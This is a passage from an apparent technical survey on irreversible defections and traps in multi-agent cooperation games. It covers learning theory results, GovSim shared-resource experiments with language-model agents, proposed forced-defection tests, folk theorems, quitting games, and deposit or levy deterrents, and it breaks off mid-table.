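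The experiment shows slow detection, not a trap. Play resumes after every point, and two players who start cooperating late can still earn what they could have earned at the beginning. Peysakhovich and Lerer conclude that CCC needs long games when rewards are very noisy or when the game takes a long time to settle into its long-run behaviour. If a game has a trap, making it longer does not help, because cooperation may already be lost for good by the time the agent responds.

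In the delayed collapse, for example, suppose two players have cooperated for a hundred rounds when one defects, and the other is a CCC agent with a threshold of 2.7. The agent earns 0 in that round, which lowers its average reward to 2.97, and then earns 3 in each of the next 19 rounds. After the collapse it earns nothing, but its average takes another 13 rounds to fall below 2.7. It therefore starts punishing 33 rounds after the defection, when the players' actions no longer affect anyone's rewards.

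### When either action could be the fatal one

Better estimates would help in all these cases, provided the designer has a simulator in which defections do no real harm. An agent that has to learn during the actual game faces a harder problem, which Marcus Hutter described in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, with a single-agent example called "Heaven and Hell". He asked whether one policy could, over a long lifetime, do almost as well in every possible environment as the best policy for that environment.

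Suppose an agent acts for T rounds. It earns 1 a round in heaven and 0 a round in hell, and its first action permanently decides which it enters. In world A, going left leads to heaven and right leads to hell. In world B, it is the other way round. Before its first action, the agent cannot tell from its observations which world it is in.

If the agent goes left with probability p, it can expect to earn about pT in world A and (1 − p)T in world B. At least one of these is no more than T/2, while an agent that knew which world it was in would earn T. So in one of the worlds, the agent earns at most about half of what it could have, whatever it learns afterwards.

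In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter later defined a policy as self-optimizing for a set of environments if its average reward approaches the best possible average in each of them. Some sets have no such policy. Hutter proved that whenever a set has one, a Bayesian agent that gives every environment in the set some initial probability, and maximises its expected reward, is self-optimizing too. A better learning method therefore cannot help an agent that could be in either world A or world B, and the designer has to rule out one of them in advance. Hutter also shows that self-optimizing policies exist for ergodic Markov decision processes, in which an agent can recover from its early mistakes. *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence* identifies traps as the source of this difficulty, at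 least for countable sets of environments.

Some guarantees for learning agents avoid the problem by not counting early mistakes. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, after enough time, it does as well as the best policy would from the agent's current situation. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) points out that an agent that enters an inescapable hell satisfies this definition, since no policy could do better from there. In the ruined state of the running example, every policy is worth the same, so an agent that ruined the game in round one counts as optimal from round two.

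A guarantee of asymptotic optimality can even conflict with caution. According to *AIXIjs* (2017), an agent in an uncertain environment with traps can be asymptotically optimal only if it explores so boldly that it eventually falls into them. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) notes that an agent can achieve a weaker form of asymptotic optimality by entering a trap, because the best policy inside a trap is usually simple.

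Regret is a stricter measure because it compares the agent's total reward with what the best policy would have earned from the start, so it counts a fatal first action in full. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* states that no agent can keep regret growing more slowly than time in all environments, but that an agent can do so in recoverable ones, whatever it has done before. Someone who reads that a learning method is "optimal" should therefore check when the comparison starts.

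### Partners who may not forgive

An unknown partner can create the same problem in a game with no trap state. In an example from *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022), a learner knows its own payoffs and repeatedly plays the following game.

| | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner plays 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
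| Learner plays 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The partner is one of two grim-trigger players. The first plays 1 as long as the learner does, but plays safe forever once the learner has played 2. The second plays 2 as long as the learner does, but plays safe forever once the learner has played 1. A learner that knew which type it faced could average 2 against either. But the learner's first move makes one of the two types play safe forever, and the learner has to make that move before it has any evidence about which type it faces. Its best option is to choose at random and stick with that choice, which gives an expected average of 1.5 against either partner.

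In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a learner facing a grim-trigger partner can avoid permanent punishment by cooperating from the start. Loftin and Oliehoek's learner has no such safe choice, because the two partners require different kinds of cooperation. The theorems for amTFT and CCC exclude this situation by assuming that any two cooperative policies are compatible.

Loftin and Oliehoek show that the difficulty remains even if the partner always forgives in the end. They call a partner "open-ended" if a learner who settles permanently on a given action gets the same long-run average payoff, whatever has happened so far. Such a partner eventually forgives any past action, but may take any length of time to do so.

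A partner using fictitious play chooses the best reply to the learner's past actions, weighted by how often each occurred. If the learner plays 1 for a thousand rounds and then switches to 2, the partner keeps playing 1 for about another thousand. A learner who gave up on 2 after five hundred rounds would wrongly conclude that it earns nothing.

Their main theorem uses a game with N actions in which both players earn 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. For any learning method and any N of at least 3, some open-ended partner keeps the learner's average payoff below that of the best fixed action by at least ½ × ((N − 2)/N)², minus an arbitrarily small amount. With ten actions, the shortfall is about 0.32 out of a possible 1.

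The proof designs a partner to suit the learner's weakness:

- If the learner eventually settles on one action, the partner plays at random until the learner has almost certainly settled. It then matches only the action that the learner was least likely to choose.
- If the learner never stops exploring, the partner plays at random until the learner has stayed with an action for longer than it normally would, and only then begins to match it. The partner makes this waiting time long enough that the learner will probably never reach it.

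A partner who knows the learner's program this well is unlikely to turn up by chance, and for learners that may either settle or keep exploring, the partner's strategy may be impossible to compute. The theorem therefore limits what can be guaranteed but does not predict how often learning fails. Earlier methods avoid this limit by assuming that the partner responds within some fixed time, whatever has happened before. So a designer needs to know the longest a partner could take to forgive, not only that it eventually will.

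Loftin and Oliehoek also consider a form of regret that allows for mistakes by comparing the learner's earnings with what a fixed strategy could earn after the worst possible history. In the three-column game, a learner who has offended its partner and earns 1 a round has no regret by this measure, because no strategy could earn more with that partner. The impossibility result still holds in the N-action game. To get around it, they suggest assuming that a partner adapts only when it has a reason to. For example, a partner certain that the learner will always play 1 gains nothing from a grim-trigger rule, because always playing 1 itself is simpler and earns the same.

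### Learning equilibrium and mixing time

The people who deploy the agents can also coordinate on their learning methods. *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, a June 2020 working draft by Clifton and Riché, treats the choice of learning algorithm as a game. Each person submits an algorithm, and their payoff is the long-run average reward it earns. The algorithms form a *learning equilibrium* if neither person could gain by submitting a different one.

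Their construction divides time into blocks. In each block, the agent spends some rounds learning a policy and then uses it for N rounds. The agent learns a cooperative policy if the other agent cooperated throughout the previous block, and a punishment policy otherwise. After one block of punishment, the agent cooperates again. The theorem assumes that each agent can check whether the other's actions match those of the agreed algorithm.

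Here the length of a punishment depends on how long the agent takes to learn the punishment policy and how long that policy takes to produce its long-run average reward. amTFT's theorem leaves out both. The second depends on the game's mixing time, which is roughly the number of rounds until the starting state no longer affects where the players are likely to be. Clifton and Riché assume uniform ergodicity, which means that under any fixed pair of policies, the probability of being in each state after t rounds differs from its long-run value by at most K × γ^t, where K is a constant and γ is below 1. The effect of the starting state, averaged over a block of N rounds, is then at most proportional to 1 / (N(1 − γ)), so the blocks must get longer as γ approaches 1 to keep this bound small.

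In the repair game, for example, suppose the players start a block in the damaged state, both help with repairs until they succeed, and then cooperate. The chance that the damage remains after t rounds is (1 − q)^t, so γ is 1 − q. Each player gets −1 instead of 3 in each round of repair, and repairs take 1/q rounds on average. Over a block of N rounds, the damage therefore lowers each player's expected average payoff by at most 4 / (qN).

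| Chance of repair per round (q) | γ | Block length that keeps the loss below 0.1 a round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 80 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 800 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 4,000 |
| 0 | 1 | None |

In the last row, players can never leave the damaged state, so the mixing time is infinite and the starting state matters however long the block is. The theorem does not strictly cover the other rows either, because it requires uniform ergodicity for *every* pair of policies, and two players who never help stay in the damaged state for ever.

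Measuring the mixing time by simulation can easily fail to show that it is infinite. Two cooperators who start in the good state never leave it, so their average reward settles at once and the game appears to mix immediately. The infinite mixing time appears only in runs that start after a defection.

Clifton and Riché call the ergodicity assumption "unrealistic" and perhaps the most important shortcoming of their framework when applied to real agents. They planned to develop versions for arbitrary environments.

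Their experiments also drop the assumption that agents can check each other's algorithms. Each agent instead runs a statistical test on samples from the other's last 200 actions, and punishes if these fit a defecting algorithm better than a cooperative one. The method led to mutual cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and in Coins. When the other agent was a selfish learner in Coins, punishment reduced that learner's payoffs but also left the punisher with very low payoffs. Players in both games have time to collect evidence before responding, but in a game with a trap, any one of those 200 actions could end cooperation for good.

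### Practical checks

A designer with a simulator can look for traps in the following way.

1. Force a defection, then let both players follow their cooperative policies for a long time. Compare each player's average reward with runs that had no defection. Repeat this for double defections and for defections by the designer's own agent, since a false alarm would cause one.
2. If the average does not recover, train new cooperative policies that start from the damaged state, because the old ones have hardly any experience there. If the new policies regain the earlier rewards, the state is not a trap. If they don't, the state may be a trap or the training may have failed, so the designer should treat it as a trap until there is evidence of a way back.
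3. Choose the length of the simulations from the discount factor and the largest possible difference in reward. It is not enough to double the length and see whether the estimate changes. In the delayed collapse, simulations of 5, 10 and 20 rounds all give 2.
4. Choose the number of copies from the rarest event that would matter. To have a 95% chance of seeing an outcome that follows 1% of defections, one needs 299 copies.
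5. Turn off automatic resets unless the real game has them too. A simulator that restarts after every loss makes all damage look temporary.
6. Put an upper limit on the punishment length k. If no k below the limit outweighs the gain, the agent should alert its operator instead of continuing to search or starting a punishment that cannot work.
7. Test how a partner reacts to a defection on a copy of the partner, if one is available. In the real game the test could itself cause the permanent loss.

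These checks can only find traps that the simulator contains. If its builder assumed that fish stocks always grow back, no number of simulated rounds will show a collapse, so someone who knows the real system also has to review the transition rules.

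## Testing agents in shared-resource games that can collapse

In a simulated commons, several agents draw on one resource that grows back. In some of these simulations, unlike in Fishery, the resource never recovers if the agents overuse it badly enough. These simulations are therefore good for testing what one defection does to a group that has been cooperating. Most experiments so far have instead measured how long a group can keep the resource alive.

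### A lake with a point of no return

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents manage a common resource. In its fishing version, five agents share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately and at the same time, then see what everyone caught and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, nobody can catch anything again. A run lasts 12 months.

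From a full lake, the five agents can take a total of 50 tons a month indefinitely, which is 10 tons each. The next table shows what happens if one agent takes more for a single month while the other four take 10 tons each. The figures for this lake are calculated from the rules, not results from GovSim.

| Lone defector's catch | Left in the lake | Stock next month | Further months without fishing until the lake is full |
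|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| 30 | 30 | 60 | 1 |
| 50 | 10 | 20 | 3 |
| 56 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 58 | 2 | 4 | Never |

The 5-ton limit applies to the stock at the start of a month, after the fish have doubled. A lake left with 4 tons therefore survives, because the stock doubles to 8, but a lake left with 2 tons reaches only 4 and collapses. If the check came before the doubling, 4 tons would also be too few, so experimenters should confirm the order in the code.

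Whether the lake can recover from a given catch depends on how much fish it held beforehand. Suppose one agent takes 35 tons while each of the others takes the sustainable share, a tenth of what is in the lake. If the lake held 100 tons, 25 are left, and one month without fishing refills it. If it held 80 tons, 13 are left, and refilling it takes two months without fishing. If it held 60 tons, only 1 is left, and the stock never recovers.

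The agents in GovSim may not know that the fish stock can't recover once it falls below 5 tons. The basic rules in their prompt explain that the remaining fish double, but don't mention the 5-ton limit. An agent that reasoned correctly from those rules would expect 2 tons to grow back to 100 in six months. To test whether the prospect of permanent loss deters defection, the experimenter would have to tell the agents about the limit.

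### Forcing one defection

The test needs two copies of the same game, which differ in a single action:

1. Let the agents play until they have cooperated for several months, then save the whole state of the game, including each agent's memory.
2. Start two copies from the saved state. In one, replace one agent's catch with a larger one for a single month, then let that agent choose for itself again. Leave the other copy alone as a control.
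3. Run both copies for the same length of time and record the stock and every agent's catch.
4. Repeat this with many random seeds, several sizes of catch and several starting stocks.

Three measurements describe the outcome. The chance of return is the share of pairs in which the stock and the catches return to within, say, 5% of the control run and stay there for, say, three months. The time to return runs from the defection to the start of that period. The lasting loss is the difference in monthly catch that remains at the end. If a game ends while the stock is still recovering, the experimenter should record it as unfinished, not as a failure to return.

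The control matters because a group may ruin the lake on its own. It also accounts for normal variation in the agents' behaviour, if the experimenter averages over enough pairs.

Suppose five agents cooperate for three months, then one defects in month 4. The table shows catches over all 12 months for three ways the game could continue.

| What happens | Group's catch in month 12 | Defector's total | Each other agent's total |
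|---|---|---|---|
| Control, no defection | 50 | 120 | 120 |
| Defector takes 50, then the group lets the lake refill | 50 | 136 | 96 |
| Defector takes 50, then the group takes half the stock each month | 10 | 96 | 56 |
| Defector takes 60 and empties the lake | 0 | 90 | 40 |

In the second row, the agents stop fishing for two months and take 30 tons in the month after that, and the lake is full again in month 8. The chance of return would be 100% and the lasting loss zero, yet the defector gains 16 tons and each of the others loses 24. A test that reported only whether cooperation returned would not show that the defector had gained by defecting.

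In the third row, nobody overfishes after month 4. Each month the agents find 20 tons and take 10, and the remaining 10 double to 20. The agents are cooperating again, in that they take only what the lake can replace, but the lake never refills. The experimenter therefore has to record the stock as well as whether the agents overfish. It also helps to compute the fastest recovery the rules allow, which shows whether the lake stayed low because of the agents' behaviour or because no strategy could have restored it.

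The month of the defection matters too. An agent that empties the lake gains 50 tons at once but gives up 10 in each remaining month, so defecting lowers its total if it does so before month 7 and raises it if it does so after month 7. GovSim's agents cannot make this calculation because the rules mention only income over "many months", but agents that know the final month could. An early defection also leaves more time to observe a return.

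With language models, the agent whose catch the experimenter changed will also have to discuss it with the others. GovSim stores memories of the form "John wanted to catch 10 tons of fish, and caught 10 tons". If the experimenter changes only the second number, the agent can truthfully call the large catch an accident. If the experimenter changes both numbers, the agent's memory describes a deliberate defection. The first version tests whether the group forgives an accident and the second tests whether it forgives a deliberate defection, and the group may well respond to them differently.

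Detecting rare permanent losses again takes many runs. If the lake recovers in all five pairs, the true chance of recovery could still be as low as 55%.

### What GovSim found in 2024

Piatti and colleagues tested each model on the lake, on a pasture and on a polluted river, with five runs on each. The three resources follow the same mathematical rules. Eight of the 13 models in their main results never kept a resource going for the full 12 months. The other five succeeded in the following shares of their runs.

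| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average survival in months | Average total catch per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude-3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 | 31.5 |

An agent in a group that always fished sustainably would have caught 120 tons. By contrast, four models averaged exactly one month of survival and a catch of 20 tons per agent, so the five agents took all 100 tons in the first month. This collapse was permanent after one round, but all five agents caused it together, and they had never cooperated beforehand.

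Much of the overuse seems to come from poor reasoning about consequences, not deliberate defection. Models that were better at calculating a sustainable catch also survived longer. Reminding the agents what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount raised average survival by four months. Among the stronger models, removing the discussion between harvests increased overuse by 22%. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), a later study of groups with unequal power, likewise attributes most of GovSim's failures to an inability to reason about long-term effects.

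The reminder may help less when the lake is already damaged. It states how much agents can take before the stock shrinks, so agents who take exactly that amount will keep the lake at its depleted level, as in the third row of the worked example. This shows up in total catch but not in survival rate, because a lake held at 20 tons for the rest of the run counts as a success just as a full one does. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reuses five of GovSim's measures (survival time, survival rate, total gain, inequality and over-usage), and none of them records whether a damaged resource returned to its earlier level.

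GovSim comes closest to forcing a defection in its newcomer experiment. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to establish a norm before a fifth joined them. The newcomer was told to maximise its own profit and did not know what the others had agreed. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3% and the average catch from 66.0 to 34.8. In one run, the newcomer took a large catch in month 4, discussed it with the others and then fished less.

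That run shows that a group can restrain an overfisher, but we can't estimate from the experiment how often this happens. The newcomer kept its selfish goal for the rest of the game, so the others faced a continuing threat. The comparison runs also had five ordinary agents from the start, rather than an otherwise identical group without the newcomer. With 15 runs in each condition, the fall in survival amounts to three runs, which could easily be chance.

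### Apples that stop growing back

The older benchmark for learning agents, from *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), places agents on a grid where they collect apples. An empty spot grows a new apple with a probability that depends on how many apples remain within a radius of 2. If none remain, the probability is zero, so agents can permanently deplete any patch on the map by taking all its apples.

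| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait in steps |
|---|---|---|
| More than 4 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 0 | 0 | Never |

An agent that picks one apple from a dense patch does almost no harm, but if it picks the last apple in an isolated patch, no more apples grow there until the game resets after 1,000 steps. The other patches keep producing, so the loss resembles the permanent downgrade more than mutual ruin.

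Each agent learned independently from its own rewards, and the group went through three phases. For roughly the first 900 games, the agents moved about clumsily and the apples stayed plentiful. They then became good at harvesting and stripped the map. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had acted at random. After about 1,500 games, the yield began to recover. The agents had learned to use a "time-out beam" that removes another agent for 25 steps, which left fewer of them harvesting at any moment. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents often exhausted the apples before the end of a game.

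This recovery took place across games, not within one. The simulator put the apples back after each collapse, so the agents could learn from hundreds of collapses, whereas agents in a real commons might get only one. The experiment is therefore evidence that agents can learn to avoid a trap when the resource is restored each time they fall into it. To test the effect of a forced defection, researchers could save a game in which one apple remains in a patch, run two copies, make an agent pick the apple in one and leave it in the other, and compare the harvests up to the reset.

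*SocialJax* (2025), a newer set of environments for learning agents, includes a version of this game called Harvest: Open. Its researchers trained cooperative and selfish policies the same way as in the amTFT and CCC experiments, then mixed them in different proportions over 30 games. A single defector severely cut the other agents' returns. But the defector follows a selfish policy for the whole game, so the result measures the damage one agent can do, which may be far more than the damage from one action.

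### Collapse under sustained overuse

If one agent takes 20 tons instead of 10 in a single month, the lake's stock falls from 100 tons to 80. The group can refill the lake by taking 30 tons instead of 50 the next month, which is 4 tons less per agent. If the same agent takes 20 tons every month and the others keep taking 10, the stock falls from 100 to 80 to 40, and the group empties the lake in the third month. That collapse doesn't show that the first overdraft was irreparable.

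Most recent results with language models are of the second kind. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (2025) gives agents in GovSim uncooperative strategies, such as greedy exploitation and deception, which they plan and adapt over several turns. Cooperative groups kept the resource stable for all 12 rounds, while the uncooperative strategies made it collapse within one to seven. Because these strategies continue after the first defection, we can't tell from the results whether the groups could have recovered from it.

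The original benchmark result has also changed with newer models. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated part of GovSim and added newer models. They confirmed that large models could sustain the lake with or without the reminder about everyone's behaviour, while smaller ones needed it. They also mixed DeepSeek-V3 with the weaker GPT-4o-mini in one group and found that strong models can lead weak ones to behave more like them. A group may therefore need only some members who understand that the fish need time to replenish for the lake to recover. The samples were small, with three runs for each replicated setting and five for each new one.

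In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight more recent models, mostly smaller ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, on an extended version of the lake game. Five agents again share up to 100 tons for 12 rounds, but each now needs 7 tons per round. An agent that falls short draws on its savings and leaves the game permanently once they run out. Some groups could also write rules as short computer programs and vote on them.

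| Lake | Survived to the end, no rule-making | Survived to the end, with rule-making |
|---|---|---|
| Supports all five agents | 72.5% | 85.0% |
| Shrinks until it has no slack | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| Shrinks until it cannot feed all five | 20.0% | 25.0% |

A run counts as surviving here if at least one agent is left at the end. On the first lake, fewer runs ended with nobody having starved, 52.5% without rule-making and 75.0% with it. The difference between those two conditions was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons. The figures are not directly comparable with GovSim's, because the need for food adds a second way to fail.

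That need also changes which damage a group can repair. To refill a lake with 20 tons in it as fast as possible, the agents would catch nothing for two rounds and 6 tons each in the third, which uses up 15 tons of savings per agent. An agent that catches 10 tons and eats 7 needs five rounds to save that much. After early overfishing, a group may have to keep fishing a depleted lake because its agents lack the savings to wait. Rehm's results fit this. On the lake that cannot feed everyone, a shared reserve of 100 tons at the start raised the share of runs without starvation from 2.5% to 27.5%.

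Some overuse has nothing to do with defection. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of prompting identical agents in GovSim without communication. Agents that tried to predict one another's choices reached a total gain of 207, while those that worked out a division of labour from the situation and their assigned roles reached 400. If a group can exhaust a resource because its members fail to coordinate, a collapse after a forced defection could also come from failed coordination, without any agent retaliating.

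*Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems* (2024) introduces a disturbance at a chosen moment in another version of the apple game. It either removes apples suddenly or adds bots that harvest unsustainably for a length of time that the experimenter can set. Removing apples tests whether agents can cope with a loss that nobody caused. Adding the bots very briefly would come close to forcing a defection, although the offender would be an outsider who then leaves, not a partner whom the others must decide whether to trust. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) compares people with GPT-4 agents in such a game, but its disruptive agent harvests throughout.

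### Single forced deviations, without a resource to lose

No published experiment on a commons that can collapse appears to have forced one agent in a cooperating group to defect once and then compared the outcome with a control run. Researchers do use this design in market games, where agents cooperate by keeping prices high or output low.

*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) makes one learning agent choose its most profitable price for one period and then return to its learned policy. It measures the deviator's profit over 100 periods as a proportion of what it would have earned without deviating. As in the work by Calvano and colleagues, the punishment was brief and prices recovered gradually. In this study, prices recovered because each agent matched the other's small increases.

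*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) reports the same kind of test on 1,024 pairs of agents that had learned to set prices by trial and error. When one agent was forced to cut its price for one period, the other lowered its own in 1,013 pairs. Both prices returned to their earlier pattern in 1,006 pairs, or 98.2%, after an average of 4.7 periods. This is far stronger evidence that cooperation returns than any commons experiment offers. Yet in 1,023 of the pairs, at least one agent could have earned more by changing its strategy while its partner's stayed the same, so the return to cooperation does not show that the agents' strategies made defection unprofitable.

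*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) gives a small example of a language model returning to cooperation, in a game where each agent chooses how much to produce and cooperation means producing 3.75. In round 6 the researchers forced one agent up to 5.625, and the other retaliated with 5.0. In round 7 they forced the first agent down to 2.5, and the other went back to 3.75. This shows that the model could resume cooperating after a conciliatory move, but the researchers forced that move, and one sequence can't show how often agents would do so.

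In all three market games, the agents can earn the same profits again as soon as both resume their earlier behaviour. The 98.2% therefore measures forgiveness when nothing more is needed to restore the payoffs. On the lake, agents that forgave just as readily would still have to stop fishing for months to let the stock recover, and if a catch had left 2 tons, it would not recover at all.

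## Deterring the first defection when it cannot be repaired

A lone defector in the safe refuge game gains 11, and its partner can do nothing afterwards to take that gain away. Any deterrent must therefore be in place beforehand. It could be an immediate penalty, a lower payoff in the refuge, or an obstacle that stops the attempt. Some games need none of these because patience alone can sustain cooperation, and game theorists have worked out conditions that guarantee this.

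### What patience can guarantee

The *folk theorem* for repeated games states, roughly, that sufficiently patient players can sustain any average payoffs that some joint play produces, provided each player gets more than its *minmax payoff*. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest average the others can hold it to when it responds as well as possible. In the ordinary repeated game, a player can still earn 1 a round against a constant defector, so the minmax payoff is 1 and patient players can sustain 3 each.

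Dutta (1995), in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*, extended the result to many of the stochastic games that economists study. Renault and Ziliotto (2014), in *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs*, list his assumptions:

- The long-run average payoffs that the players can reach together are the same from every starting state.
- With two players, these payoffs fill an area, not just a line or a point. This leaves room to punish one player without punishing the other equally.
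- Each player's long-run minmax payoff is the same from every starting state.

A defection may then change the state, but it cannot change what patient players can later promise or threaten.

*The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Fudenberg and Yamamoto, 2010) uses a condition that is easier to check. A game is *irreducible* if, whatever any single player does, the other players can move it from any state to any other with positive probability, perhaps in several steps.

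This condition limits how long the starting state can matter. In a game with n states, the other players can reach any given state within n rounds with at least some fixed probability p by choosing their actions at random. The average wait is then at most n/p rounds, which is 30 rounds with three states and p = 0.1. The first 30 rounds account for 96% of the total weight at δ = 0.9 but only 3% at δ = 0.999. These theorems describe the limit as δ approaches 1, so they guarantee little for players with δ = 0.9.

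Irreducibility is stricter than Dutta's assumptions. In the repair game, one player can keep the damage in place forever by refusing to help, so the game is not irreducible. But the two players together can always get back to earning 3 each, and either can hold the other to 1 from both states, so the game satisfies Dutta's assumptions. As in the search for traps, the states should leave out any record of past actions, because Fudenberg and Yamamoto note that such a record can make an irreducible game look reducible.

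*Stochastic Games with Hidden States* (Yamamoto, 2018) proves a folk theorem for games in which the players see only noisy information about the state. Under its condition, the payoffs that patient players can sustain do not depend on their initial beliefs about the state. *A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes* (Pęski and Wiseman, 2015) lets the rounds get shorter while impatience and the rate of state changes stay fixed. An action in any one round then rarely changes the state, so players have time to respond. Shorter rounds would not help in the safe refuge, where one defection is certain to change the state.

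### Which assumptions a trap removes

The next table applies Dutta's assumptions to the three trap games, using long-run averages.

| | Cooperative payoffs before a lone defection | Best payoffs afterwards | Defector's minmax payoff before | Defector's minmax payoff afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual ruin | 3 each | 0 each | 0 | 0 |
| Safe refuge | 3 each | 4 to the defector, 0 to the victim | 1 | 4 |
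| Permanent downgrade | 3 each | 2 each | 1 | 1 |

The first assumption fails in all three traps, so the players cannot restore the old payoffs. The assumption about minmax payoffs fails only in the refuge, where a player who defects raises its own minmax payoff from 1 to 4. That is more than it earned by cooperating, so no later threat can make it regret the defection. Deterrence still works in the other two games because the defector's minmax payoff does not rise.

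No folk theorem could cover every stochastic game. Fudenberg and Yamamoto note that any one-shot game can serve as the first round of a stochastic game whose second state is absorbing. If two players play the Prisoner's Dilemma once and then receive fixed payoffs forever, patience gives them no reason to cooperate in the first round.

Greater patience may not even help steadily. In one of Renault and Ziliotto's examples, player 1 can take an average of 1/2 for ever, leaving player 2 with nothing, or let the game go on. Player 2 then has the same choice with the roles reversed. If both let the game go on, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 0 each round until they jointly and permanently switch to 0 for player 1 and 1 for player 2. If they fail to act together, each loses 1 a round for ever.

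Each player needs an average of at least 1/2 to keep cooperating, and together they never get more than 1, so each must get exactly 1/2. This requires δ^N = 1/2, where N is the whole number of rounds before the switch. The condition can be met at δ ≈ 0.891 (N = 6) and δ ≈ 0.906 (N = 7), but not at δ = 0.9, where player 1 takes its 1/2 at once. Cooperation can therefore be stable at one discount factor and unstable at a higher one.

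### Games that end when one player quits

In a *quitting game*, each player chooses in every round whether to continue or quit. The game ends as soon as anyone quits, and the payoffs depend on who quit in that round. If nobody ever quits, the players receive another fixed set of payoffs.

Nobody can punish a player after the game has ended, so the final payoffs have to deter defection. Never quitting is an equilibrium exactly when no player would get more by quitting alone. Suppose quitting stands for defecting and the payoffs are long-run averages. In mutual ruin, a player who quits gets 0 instead of 3, so nobody gains by quitting. In the refuge, a player who quits alone gets 4 instead of 3. If two players who quit together get 1 each, both quit in the first round.

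With more players, it is hard even to show that a stable way of playing exists. Researchers look for an ε-equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount ε by changing strategy. Ashkenazi-Golan, Krasikov and colleagues (2020) report in *Absorption Paths and Equilibria in Quitting Games* that every quitting game with two or three players has an ε-equilibrium for every ε above 0, but that the question was open for games with more players. According to *Quitting Games and Linear Complementarity Problems* (2017), every three-player quitting game has an ε-equilibrium of one of two simple forms: either each player quits with the same probability in every round, or at most one player might quit in any given round. One known four-player game has no ε-equilibrium of either form when ε is small, although it has a more complicated one.

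*A Stochastic Game without Approximate Equilibria* (2023) states a belief that some quitting game has no approximate equilibrium at all, but does not give an example. More recent work has found further classes of games that do have one:

- Solan and Vieille (2025), in *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure*, study games that pay nothing until they end and something positive to everyone when they do. They prove that an equilibrium payoff exists if, in every connected group of safe action combinations, there is a point from which several players can end the game together but none of them can do so alone.
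- Simon, Solan and Tomkowicz (2026), in *Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration*, allow the payoffs from quitting to change over time. They prove that an ε-equilibrium exists for any three players. For more than three, their proof requires that the players keep observing enough shared random events, such as a coin toss in every round.

These results do not establish whether players will cooperate. The refuge version of the quitting game also has an equilibrium, but in it everyone quits at once. Whether a game has an equilibrium with particular payoffs is a separate question. *Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games* (2026) reports that, in a related class of games, no algorithm can answer this question exactly in every case, and gives the first algorithm for an approximate version.

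### Deposits and levies

Suppose each player in the safe refuge gives a deposit to a third party, who pays it to the partner if the player defects alone. Defecting alone gains a player 11, so to deter this the deposit must be larger than 11, or 12.2 if the payment comes a round late. If both defect, the payments cancel.

Mutual defection is no longer stable if a defector's deposit of 12 goes to the partner who cooperated. A player whose partner always defects then gets 12 by cooperating once and 10 by defecting for ever. If the third party kept the deposit, cooperating with such a partner would earn nothing, and the players could remain stuck in mutual defection.

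A deposit also deters only a player who expects to get it back. If δ = 0.9 is the chance of another round, a deposit that the third party returns at the end keeps its full value. If δ instead reflects impatience, the deposit has to earn about 11% interest a round to keep its value.

Alternatively, the third party could charge a levy of more than 1.22 a round, which would push the defector's income in the refuge below the earlier limit of 2.78 a round.

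| Discount factor | Deposit must exceed | Levy per round must exceed | Defector's net payoff in the refuge must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 11 | 1.22 | 2.78 |
| 0.99 | 101 | 1.02 | 2.98 |

More patient players need a larger deposit, because they gain more by defecting. At δ = 0.99 the deposit is worth more than 33 rounds of cooperative income, and the players need it before the first round. The levy becomes smaller as players become more patient, but the third party must be able to collect it for as long as the defector stays in the refuge.

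Both remedies depend on an enforcer that can see who defected and take the money, and that will not keep it unjustly. If the players had such an enforcer, they might ask it to prevent the defection instead.

### Checks that block an attempt

Suppose a check catches an attempted defection with probability p. A blocked attempt earns the cooperative payoff of 3, the players stay in the good state, and they then defect against each other for k rounds as punishment. If the punishment costs the offender L, an attempt is unprofitable when

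(1 − p) × 11 < p × L, or p > 11 / (11 + L)

| Rounds of punishment after a blocked attempt | Cost to the offender (L) | Share of attempts the check must catch |
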